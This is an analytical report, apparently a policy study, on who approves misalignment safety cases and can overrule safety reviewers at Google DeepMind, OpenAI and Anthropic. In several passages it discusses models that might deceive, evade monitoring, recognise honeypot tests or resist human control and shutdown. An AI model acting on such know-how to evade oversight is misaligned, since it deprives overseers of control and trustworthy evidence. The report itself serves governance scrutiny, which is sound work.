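For misuse, the approver may consider whether other companies' public models are just as capable and less well protected. The factors listed for misalignment and AI research don't include this comparison. The lists contain only examples, so the approver could presumably still make it, but the omission is sensible because reasoning about marginal risk suits misuse better than misalignment. Anthropic's exception for marginal risk doesn't distinguish between the two.

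At the stealth level, a model can also pass without relying on safeguards if Google DeepMind concludes that it is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would lead to significant harm. Arguments about a model's propensities are the kind that most need a written case for reviewers to challenge, but the rules do not require one at this level.

Further training does not have to wait for the governance function. The only condition is that the model's weights are secured against theft and tampering. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each research threshold but accepts a lower one it judges adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers provide for similar models. Under version 2.0, a response plan could put "deployment or further development on hold" if the available safeguards might not be enough. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not include that sentence.

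Google DeepMind may skip the capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, meaning small private releases to particular outside groups, such as a few trusted testers. The governance function must still find the residual risk acceptable "even if the model has reached" one of the levels. This most likely means that the function assumes the worst about the model's abilities and judges whether such a small release would be safe anyway. The function also needs a safety case if the model has reached a critical level, but without an assessment the company may not know whether it has. The footnote containing this exemption does not limit the number of testers or how long they may use the model.

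After a release, incidents and monitoring may lead staff to revise a safety case. They must send "material updates" to the governance function for review, which may lead to further changes in the case or the risk assessment. Google DeepMind does not require the function to reapprove the deployment and does not suspend the deployment during the review. It also sets no deadline, such as the 14 days that Delaney and colleagues propose, and does not specify who decides whether an update is material.

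### The three councils

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's written rules, from February 2025, gave its AGI Safety Council a job other than approving safety cases. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) That version is also the likely source of the assumption that the council approves them.

Version 2.0 required a response plan for any model that reached an alert threshold. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council would review and approve the plan. The words "such as" and "and/or" meant that Google DeepMind did not commit itself to a particular approver. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework. A separate rule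 gave approval of safety cases to "the appropriate corporate governance body". The same councils may well have approved both response plans and safety cases, but Google DeepMind did not commit itself to that.

The approval rule in version 2.0 was also limited to levels of misuse, which then included misuse of models for AI research. It did not apply to misalignment as such. The company wrote that developers "should" make a safety case about deceptive alignment, its term for AI systems that purposefully undermine human control, and that it expected to adopt a similar process later.

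In version 3.0, the company left out the governance section and all three names in it. It also described its approach to misalignment as "illustrative only" and set no criteria for accepting the risk. The approval rule covered misalignment only as one of the risks that a safety case about AI research had to consider. Version 3.1 is stronger on this point because it gives the stealth level its own criteria and requires approval for deployments at that level.

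| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves response plans | Bodies "such as" the three councils | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who judges safety cases | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | "The appropriate governance function" | "The appropriate governance function" |
| What that body must find | The safety case is adequate | The safety case is adequate | The residual risk is acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels |
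| Which deployments wait at the AI research levels | General availability | External and large-scale internal | External and high-risk internal |
| Who reviews how the company follows the framework | AGI Safety Council | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

The third row of the table shows a change like the one Anthropic made in its own policy. Until April 2026, the approver had to find the safety case's argument adequate. Now the approver has to find the risk acceptable, and the safety case "supplements" the assessment of that risk. An approver who believed a model was safe despite a poorly argued safety case had to refuse under version 3.0 but could arguably consent under version 3.1.

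Version 3.1 has a governance section again (section 4), but it is three sentences long and does not name any council, committee or executive. The company describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and its responsibilities as clearly defined at all levels. It says the structure includes legal, compliance and safety reviews, "with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight".

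Outside sources kept naming the councils after version 3.0 of the framework dropped their names. In November 2025, two months after version 3.0, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies, still quoted the list of councils from version 2.0. The technology news site Dataconomy describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as working with the AGI Safety Council to oversee research and development. The same article covers harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind added to the framework in version 3.0. The councils may therefore have kept working after that version, unless Dataconomy relied on an older description.

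The governance section of version 2.0 did not list the members, chairs or reporting lines of the councils, but the councils' names showed that two belonged to Google DeepMind and the third to Google as a whole. Someone outside the laboratory that built the model would therefore have read any plan sent to the third council. Under version 3.1, nobody outside Google can tell whether a safety case is sent to anyone outside Google DeepMind.

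The framework also does not specify which staff write the assessments. The AI Responsibility team does some of Google's risk testing, and its move to global affairs raised the fears that Blueprint for Free Speech reported. Helen King, who leads the team and co-wrote the announcement of version 3.0, replied that its work, staff numbers and access to the laboratory would not change. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian-language article based on reporting by Quartz, includes her reply and describes the team's work as testing for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and studying how chatbots affect their users. The article does not mention misalignment, so the move may have little effect on misalignment safety cases.

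### The Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council

Two months before version 3.1 came out, Google described two other bodies in its *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI. According to the report, model launches go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". Applications built on the models go through separate reviews.

For external deployments, this forum is the best candidate for the unnamed governance function. It belongs to Google DeepMind, Google says it "approves" releases, and it would be odd if a different body gave the consent that a release depends on. But Google does not mention safety cases or residual risk when describing the forum, and the framework does not mention the forum. The forum might judge a safety case itself, or it might only check that another body, such as the AGI Safety Council, has done so.

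It is even less clear whether the forum has any say over internal use. Google describes the forum's work as reviewing launches, which usually means making something available to customers. The glossary of version 3.1 also counts internal deployments, which are restricted to Google employees, as "model releases", so the forum could in principle cover them. That inference is weak because it rests on one term that two documents happen to share.

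The AGI Futures Council is more senior, but it is advisory. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of developing AGI, including technical safety. Google does not describe it as reviewing particular models or safety cases. If a director on the council learned of a doubtful case, they could presumably raise it with the rest of Alphabet's board, which has legal powers of its own.

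### Is the governance section too thin?

The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published on Substack, rates version 3.1 an improvement overall, particularly for its tracked levels and stricter security. It also calls the new governance section "thin" and criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* similarly criticised five companies, including Google DeepMind, because their frameworks "sometimes lack" clear decision authority.

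Section 4 suggests that Google might answer that the responsibilities are clear to the people who hold them, and that the framework does not need to list them. This answer has some merit, because companies reorganise often and a published list of councils can soon be wrong. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Semafor reported in *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, now leads the laboratory, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. A general phrase like "the appropriate governance function" remains accurate after such changes.

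The phrase "appropriate function" also fits any approver the company chooses. Google DeepMind could send one model's safety case to a council of safety researchers and the next model's to the executives who wanted to launch it, without amending the framework. Nobody outside the company could tell that the approver had changed. A short public list of who approves what, updated after each reorganisation, would avoid outdated names while leaving the company less of this freedom.

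The framework is easy to change. Google DeepMind reviews it at least once a year, or sooner if there is reason to doubt that it is adequate or that staff are following it. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review any new version, but the company again does not name these bodies or say that they must approve it.

### A refusal at Google DeepMind

Neither the framework nor Google's description of its forums specifies whether the internal reviewers of a misalignment safety case are the governance function or only advise it. If they are the function, the rule is strong, because Kavukcuoglu cannot go ahead with an external or high-risk internal deployment without their consent. If they only advise it, the function can find the risk acceptable even when they consider the safety case inadequate. The two documents also leave open whether Kavukcuoglu chairs the function, appoints its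 members or has no part in it.

Under the "escalation procedures" in section 4, the dispute might go to someone more senior, such as Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Google DeepMind does not say who would receive it, whether that person could overrule the governance function, or whether the deployment would wait for an answer. Anthropic's executives must pass their reviewers' comments to the board and the Trust, but version 3.1 does not require anyone to record an objection or report it to Alphabet's directors.

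The company "aims" to inform government authorities if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. But the company itself decides whether a model poses such a risk, so reviewers who had been overruled could not use the rule to involve a government.

The documents don't specify who can override a refusal or replace the people who refused. They clearly allow a model's training to continue even if every reviewer rejects the safety case, provided Google DeepMind considers the model's weights secure enough.

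## OpenAI's written rules: the Safety Advisory Group, company leadership and the board's safety committee

OpenAI, unlike Google DeepMind, names the person who can overrule its safety reviewers. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board may reverse the decision. In August 2026 the company was rewriting these rules, and in September it proposed that three senior managers each be able to veto a training run. It is unclear how that proposal fits with version 2, which deals mostly with deployment.

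### Misalignment in version 2

OpenAI built version 2 around three kinds of ability that it tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. At the High threshold, a model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical threshold, it would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI treats misalignment and malicious users as the two main ways these abilities could lead to severe harm, and does not track misalignment as an ability in itself.

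The closest equivalent to a misalignment safety case in version 2 is the part of a Safeguards Report that deals with a misaligned model. The report has to identify the ways severe harm could occur, match each one to safeguards, give evidence that the safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. It should also state any notable limitations. Version 2 does not assign a particular team to write it.

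OpenAI lists five claims that the report can make about a misaligned model, and the report has to make at least one of them for each plausible known route to severe harm. The first is that the model can't carry out the tasks involved on its own, which is what *Safety Cases* calls an inability argument. The next two are trustworthiness arguments, that the model applies human values reliably, even in unfamiliar settings, or that it follows instructions that rule out the harm. The last two are control arguments, that people and monitoring systems can catch the model in time, or that it lacks the access it would need.

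OpenAI suggests testing the monitoring claim with a deliberately hostile agent, or with testers playing one. For the claim about values, it suggests probing the model for deception and searching past deployments for signs of it. A model may recognise these probes, which is also a weakness of honeypot tests.

OpenAI's rules are less clear about when the company has to produce this material. The clearest rule is that a model at the High level for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. For self-improvement, OpenAI lists only security controls at the High level, even though a model reaches that level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Anthropic's old affirmative case and Google DeepMind's current safety case both depend on a model's ability to do AI research,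 the area where OpenAI's specific requirements are weakest.

A passage on "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, may fill the gap. OpenAI is still studying this ability, and its "potential response" is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model at High or Critical in a tracked category. If that is a rule, it would cover self-improvement too, but the heading makes it look more like a plan.

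The firmest rule applies at the Critical level, where a model needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment. OpenAI had not yet decided what those safeguards should be, so for all three abilities it instructed itself to "halt further development" until it had. But the chief executive, whom the halt restrains, also has the final say on changes to the framework. If OpenAI added the missing standard to the framework, the chief executive would decide whether to approve it and so end the halt.

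### From recommendation to decision

The Safety Advisory Group is a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders. It first reads a Capabilities Report and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. If so, the group reads the Safeguards Report and then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and recommends better ones or a more limited deployment. OpenAI asks the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

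All of these recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which an appendix on decision-making defines as one person, "the CEO or a person designated by them". That person makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the residual risk and whether to deploy. OpenAI sets no conditions on who may be designated, so the CEO, Sam Altman, could choose the executive in charge of the model under review.

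*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, lists "approving deployment" among the group's possible recommendations. "Approving" is used loosely here, because the group's consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for deployment. The appendix even allows the chief executive to decide "without the SAG's participation" (SAG is the group's abbreviation), and states that the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI presumably wanted to stop the group from blocking a decision by never finishing its review. As written, though, the rule would also let the chief executive decide before the group had looked at the safety case.

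The chief executive or the designate also appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate but sets no fixed term. If the members disagree, the chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a chief executive who chose a sympathetic chair could get a favourable recommendation over the objections of most members. The appendix has no rule on dismissing a member before the year is up. It also doesn't require any member to come from outside the company or to have no financial interest in it.

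The group has some influence earlier in the process. It makes the "final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and it approves the threat models, which describe how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. It can also demand deeper testing or obtain an independent expert's opinion. These powers matter because a model that the group places below the High threshold ordinarily needs no Safeguards Report. However, the appendix gives all final decisions to the chief executive and does not list the group's powers as exceptions.

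In urgent cases, OpenAI can ask the group to fast-track a report. OpenAI's example is a sudden change in its understanding of a model's safety. The chair should also coordinate with the chief executive on an immediate response. The rules set no deadline and don't give the chair power to suspend a deployment in the meantime.

The board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from the chief executive. OpenAI writes that "the Board may reverse a decision" if necessary, and that the board can also order a different course. The appendix gives the committee only a power of review, and whether the committee can act alone depends on its legal mandate. The chief executive does not have to wait for the board or the committee, and no rule requires him to tell them that he has rejected a recommendation, so the committee might find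 out only after a launch if it does not ask.

The standard for approval is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI doesn't specify an acceptable probability of such harm, but it tells the Safety Advisory Group to consider the baseline risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The standard therefore depends partly on how much risk OpenAI's model would add to that baseline.

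OpenAI can also lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It would first have to rigorously confirm the release, conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards would still have to be more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those Anthropic places on a marginal argument, but OpenAI adds no extra approver, while Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to consent when such an argument plays a major role.

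OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on amendments to the safety framework and the chief executive decides, as with deployments. At Anthropic, changes to the safety framework need the board's approval.

### The 2023 beta

Most of this structure dates from the first version of the framework, a "beta" released on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that the chief executive already appointed the Safety Advisory Group for year-long terms and could override it, and that the board could overrule him.

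The beta and Version 2 differ most in what the board received. In the post that introduced the beta, OpenAI wrote that the group would review all reports and "send them concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors", as quoted in Asian Lite's *OpenAI gives board veto power on risky AI*. If Altman had rejected a critical report, the directors would already have had their own copy. Version 2 does not send the board reports automatically. The board kept its power to reverse a decision but relied more on asking the right question at the right time.

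The beta also left less to the approver's judgement. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that OpenAI scored each model on a four-level risk scale after applying safeguards, and could deploy only those at "medium" or below. Only models at "high" or below could be developed further. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, in the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the separate limits for deployment and training.

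The beta scored "model autonomy" as one of its risks, so in principle it could have halted the development of a model that was too capable of acting on its own. In version 2, OpenAI split this category into three. Only self-improvement remained a tracked ability, with thresholds that trigger fixed duties. OpenAI made the other two, long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate and resist shutdown, subjects for research because it considered its account of how they lead to harm not yet mature enough.

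OpenAI produced the old scores by rerunning capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach it now calls "flawed". That objection is reasonable for misalignment, because a monitor that reliably catches sabotage may not affect the model's test performance. Examining each safeguard separately gives the approver better evidence, but the change also removes a fixed limit that staff could have cited to challenge an executive who was rushing a decision.

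### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Unlike version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the newer document treats loss of control as a separate category. Its threshold for harm is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

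Loss of control here means that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by how autonomous and deceptive they could be. A middle-tier model performs complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can evade detection even when people monitor its written reasoning. In the top tier, monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". A safety case for a top-tier model could therefore hardly rely on monitoring and would need other controls or good evidence about the model's motives.

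The tiers do not determine who may approve what. OpenAI attaches no particular safeguards to them and calls them "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement. It promises to withhold a model if the residual risk is above an acceptable level, but it does not define that level or declare any tier too dangerous to deploy.

If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", though OpenAI does not name the approver in that sentence. It promises to document why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, much like the statement of scope in a safety case. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform the document "as available and appropriate".

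The framework covers only a few cases of internal use, but they are the ones relevant to misalignment because they involve risks from models "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

Section 6, on responsibility for risk management, mostly assigns legal duties to companies within the group. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes", but the section gives them no power to approve or stop a model. For more detail on deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which gives those decisions to the chief executive.

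Although Section 7.1 is headed "Update and approval process", it also names no approver. The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five other office-holders, including the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, may propose changes. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. OpenAI then presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but neither body has to consent. OpenAI publishes these changes with its reasons within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework guarantees the Safety Advisory Group a chance to review changes that others propose, but Section 7.1 does not.

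### The rewrite and the September guidelines

In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. By 19 August 2026 it was rewriting the whole document, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Approvers urgently needed the rewrite because version 2 contained no standard for judging a Critical model's safeguards. OpenAI had also slowed its training while it strengthened its controls, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. No new version of the framework seems to have appeared by the end of November.

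OpenAI published guidelines for training safety cases on 28 September. They cover whether to start or continue a frontier reinforcement learning run, a decision that version 2 largely does not address. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the approval procedure.

After the training team completes its safety case, somebody from another team writes a dissent report identifying any flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The case must also be available to internal overseers such as the Safety and Security Committee, and auditors must have enough access to check it. If a new problem could invalidate the case, OpenAI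 wants a plan ready to immediately pause every run that depends on it.

This rule is stronger than anything in version 2. A single refusal would stop the training run under the September procedure, whereas OpenAI's chief executive may currently go ahead with a release even if the whole Safety Advisory Group objects. The dissent report would also give the approvers, and the committee if it asked, a written argument against the case by someone who did not help build it.

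OpenAI wants the senior research managers in charge of a training run to be accountable for its safety case and any incidents, and wants this to count in their performance reviews, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. That gives them a reason to take safety seriously. But one of the three vetoes also belongs to a research manager, who may therefore be approving work they are responsible for.

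The head of safety may not be fully independent of research either. OpenAI had already merged its safety and research teams under one leader, and the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, according to The Next Web. If Glaese held the research veto, one approver would manage another. The head of safety could still refuse, but would have to defy a superior who had already approved the same case.

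thezvi welcomed the vetoes and wrote that the guidelines would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to refuse is not concentrated "at one level of management". Giving the board a veto would protect the approvers best, because Altman could not quietly pressure or reassign the directors as he might a subordinate. Engineers would bring detailed knowledge but less protection.

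He also worries about OpenAI's habit of listing risks, presumably because a safety case can address every listed danger and miss one that nobody thought of. Version 2 has the same problem, since it requires a Safeguards Report to cover all the "known" routes to severe harm.

### Who approves a training safety case?

The September guidelines name three posts in answer to this, but the guidelines are not yet a settled rule. OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. It also said it was putting the recommendations into effect internally and expected them to change over the following weeks.

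By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. It described its new outside assessments as "complementing our safety cases", in a passage that thezvi quotes. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Neither statement shows that the three vetoes also took effect.

The November post requires a safety review between the stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether alignment, monitoring and other protections are together sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The company calls the results "our determinations" but doesn't identify who makes them. It says only that they "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group's role is also unclear.

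Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group itself assessed whether safeguards were sufficient. The November wording could be a loose summary of that arrangement, or it could describe a new one in which safety teams settle routine cases and send the group only the difficult ones. The new arrangement would make sense for a company that updates its models often, but whoever sorted the cases would control which ones the group saw. A training team's weak safety case could be approved without the group seeing it, because nobody had classed it as difficult.

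OpenAI can at least act quickly on a refusal. Its "Control Room" system can halt further output from models in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The system works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. The article does not say who may give the order.

The answers for different decisions come from documents of different ages and authority:

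| Decision | Source of the rule | Who reviews the case | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue a frontier reinforcement learning run | September 2026 guidelines | The author of a dissent report | Three senior leaders, each with a veto |
| Move a model from training to internal use | November 2026 post | Not stated; the Safety Advisory Group "may" be involved | Not stated |
| Use a High-level cyber model widely inside OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate |
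| Release a model | Version 2, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate |

The gap in the second row is the most troubling, because a model that moves into internal use gains access to the company's code, messages and infrastructure. Version 2 covers significant internal agents if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, so the chief executive may approve that move too, but OpenAI did not make that connection in November.

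On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, as reported in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Without an outside enforcer, a developer might be the only one to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient.

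The measure that would trigger this duty has a similar problem. OpenAI favours combining perplexity with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in ten would score 10. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the three proposed veto holders, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. Unless that changed, each company's own measurements would determine whether it owed anyone a safety case.

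### If the Safety Advisory Group objects

If the group concludes that a model's safeguards against misalignment are inadequate but Altman wants to release the model, he can reject the group's recommendation and proceed under version 2. He does not have to tell the board about the objection or give it his reasons. At Anthropic, by contrast, executives must at least send their reviewers' comments to the company's board and the Trust.

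OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, so the objection should still be recorded. Any employee can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. Staff can raise concerns about how the company implements the framework as well as about breaches, so they could complain about a decision that broke no rule. If the objection reached the directors, they could reverse Altman's decision. Altman could appoint different members to the group when the current members' one-year terms ended.

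If the dispute is over a training run, the outcome depends on whether the September vetoes are in force. If they are, the head of safety alone should be able to stop the run by refusing approval, and the run doesn't need Altman's approval. But the accounts of the guidelines include no rule against Altman overriding a veto or replacing the person who used it. If he tried, he would have support from Version 2, which gives him all final decisions under the framework. If the dispute is over moving the model from training into internal use, OpenAI has not named anyone whose refusal would block him.

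## Legal evidence: who appoints, removes and can overrule the approvers

Amodei and Altman can approve safety cases because they are chief executives, and a board can dismiss its chief executive. Whoever chooses the directors therefore has some power over the approvers, regardless of what is in the safety frameworks. At Anthropic, a trust and the company's founders choose the directors. At OpenAI, a charitable foundation chooses them. At Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, two founders of Google hold most of the shareholder votes. Charters, contracts and share terms set these arrangements, and they are harder for a company to change than a policy on its website.

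### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026, made public terms that the company had previously kept private. Anthropic had to disclose them to sell its shares, which began trading on 19 November. It had sent regulators a confidential draft of the statement in June (Anthropic, 2026).

There are five classes of share. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the rights that go with each:

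| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and others | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain matters only | No |
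| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |

The general vote elects the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders' single share keeps its 50.1 per cent of that vote however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. Seven people control the share: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A majority of them decides how to vote it, so any four can control the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei therefore has one vote in seven and, unlike some founders of listed technology companies, does not control the company alone.

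The board has seven seats. In early October, before the share sale, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed Dario and Daniela Amodei as chosen by the common shareholders and Yasmin Razavi as chosen by the preferred shareholders. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. It also had the right to fill a fourth seat, which was vacant. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, reports from the final prospectus that the Trust still elects four directors and the general vote elects three.

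The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove one of those four directors, and the founders will probably control that committee, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. One founder, Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors in that role but exempts a "controlled company", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the Trust controls most of the board seats, and the exemption allows Daniela Amodei to serve on the committee.

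If the trustees decided that Amodei had approved a dangerous model and should be removed, they would have to work through the board, because the prospectus gives them no direct power to dismiss him, as NDTV Profit notes. They could replace three of the seven directors with people who share their view. For a majority, they would also need the vote of either the director they can't replace alone or one of the three the founders can elect.

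A vacancy on the board could weaken the Trust further. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive breaks ties. If there had been six directors and the Trust's three had opposed the other three, Amodei would have had the deciding vote, presumably even on a model he had approved himself. The new charter that Anthropic adopted for the share sale may have dropped that rule.

At the time of the October filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the Trust. They are well placed to question a weak Risk Report, but the Responsible Scaling Policy requires board approval only when marginal risk plays a major role, and that approval must come from the whole board, not the committee.

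### The trustees

Trustees elect new trustees by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee, and they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to Zinner. Neither Amodei nor the shareholders have a vote. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who made his career in global health, chairs the Trust. One of its five seats was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. The first trustees, named in 2023, included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He later left and has since joined the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI.

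The Trust's makeup matters more because its role goes beyond electing directors. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it may also have to approve a Risk Report, and it decides when to demand an outside review. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with long experience of running institutions can tell when an executive is evading a question, but they may find it harder to judge whether a thousand clean honeypot tests are good evidence about a model's motives.

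The policy entitles the trustees to regular briefings and lets them approve the choice of outside reviewers. But most of the briefings come from the company, and a trustee has to suspect a problem before asking for a review of it.

### Can anyone overrule the Trust?

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement. Critics worried that Amazon and Google, which owned large stakes, might one day supply much of the supermajority, or that an activist investor might buy enough shares to remove the Trust and run Anthropic for profit.

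loops found no failsafe in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the Trust. The charter allowed the Trust's special share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only if the Trust and supermajorities of several share classes consented. loops therefore concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement.

The share sale left Anthropic's founders and employees best placed to overrule the Trust. According to thezvi, they can do so if they act together. The employees' Class E shares carry votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares that staff have pledged to charity. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, before counting extra shares that the underwriters could buy, but Zinner reports that both hold Class N shares with no general vote. The danger that critics saw in 2023,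 that investors would overrule the trustees to make more money, has therefore receded.

The case that the Trust is weak is therefore mostly about insiders. Amodei is one of the founders, and so is Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. If Kaplan still holds that post, both people who approve Risk Reports also help direct the vote that could be used against the Trust. They also have money at stake. The prospectus lists about 242 million shares for Kaplan, including certain options, worth roughly $21.5 billion at the 20 November closing price of $88.91. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but a fifth of Kaplan's holding would still be worth about $4.3 billion.

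Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the founders can't do it alone and would have to persuade employees, many of whom joined because of the company's stated concern for safety. The employees with the most votes are also those who have pledged the most shares to charity. A public attack on the trustees would also embarrass a company that has presented itself to investors as a steward of humanity's interests. In the meantime, the trustees keep their seats even if the founders disapprove of them.

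Another objection is that directors chosen by the Trust still owe duties to stockholders, as Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said in 2024. He thought they probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board did when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. If he was right, even a board that the Trust had filled with cautious people might feel unable to remove a successful chief executive.

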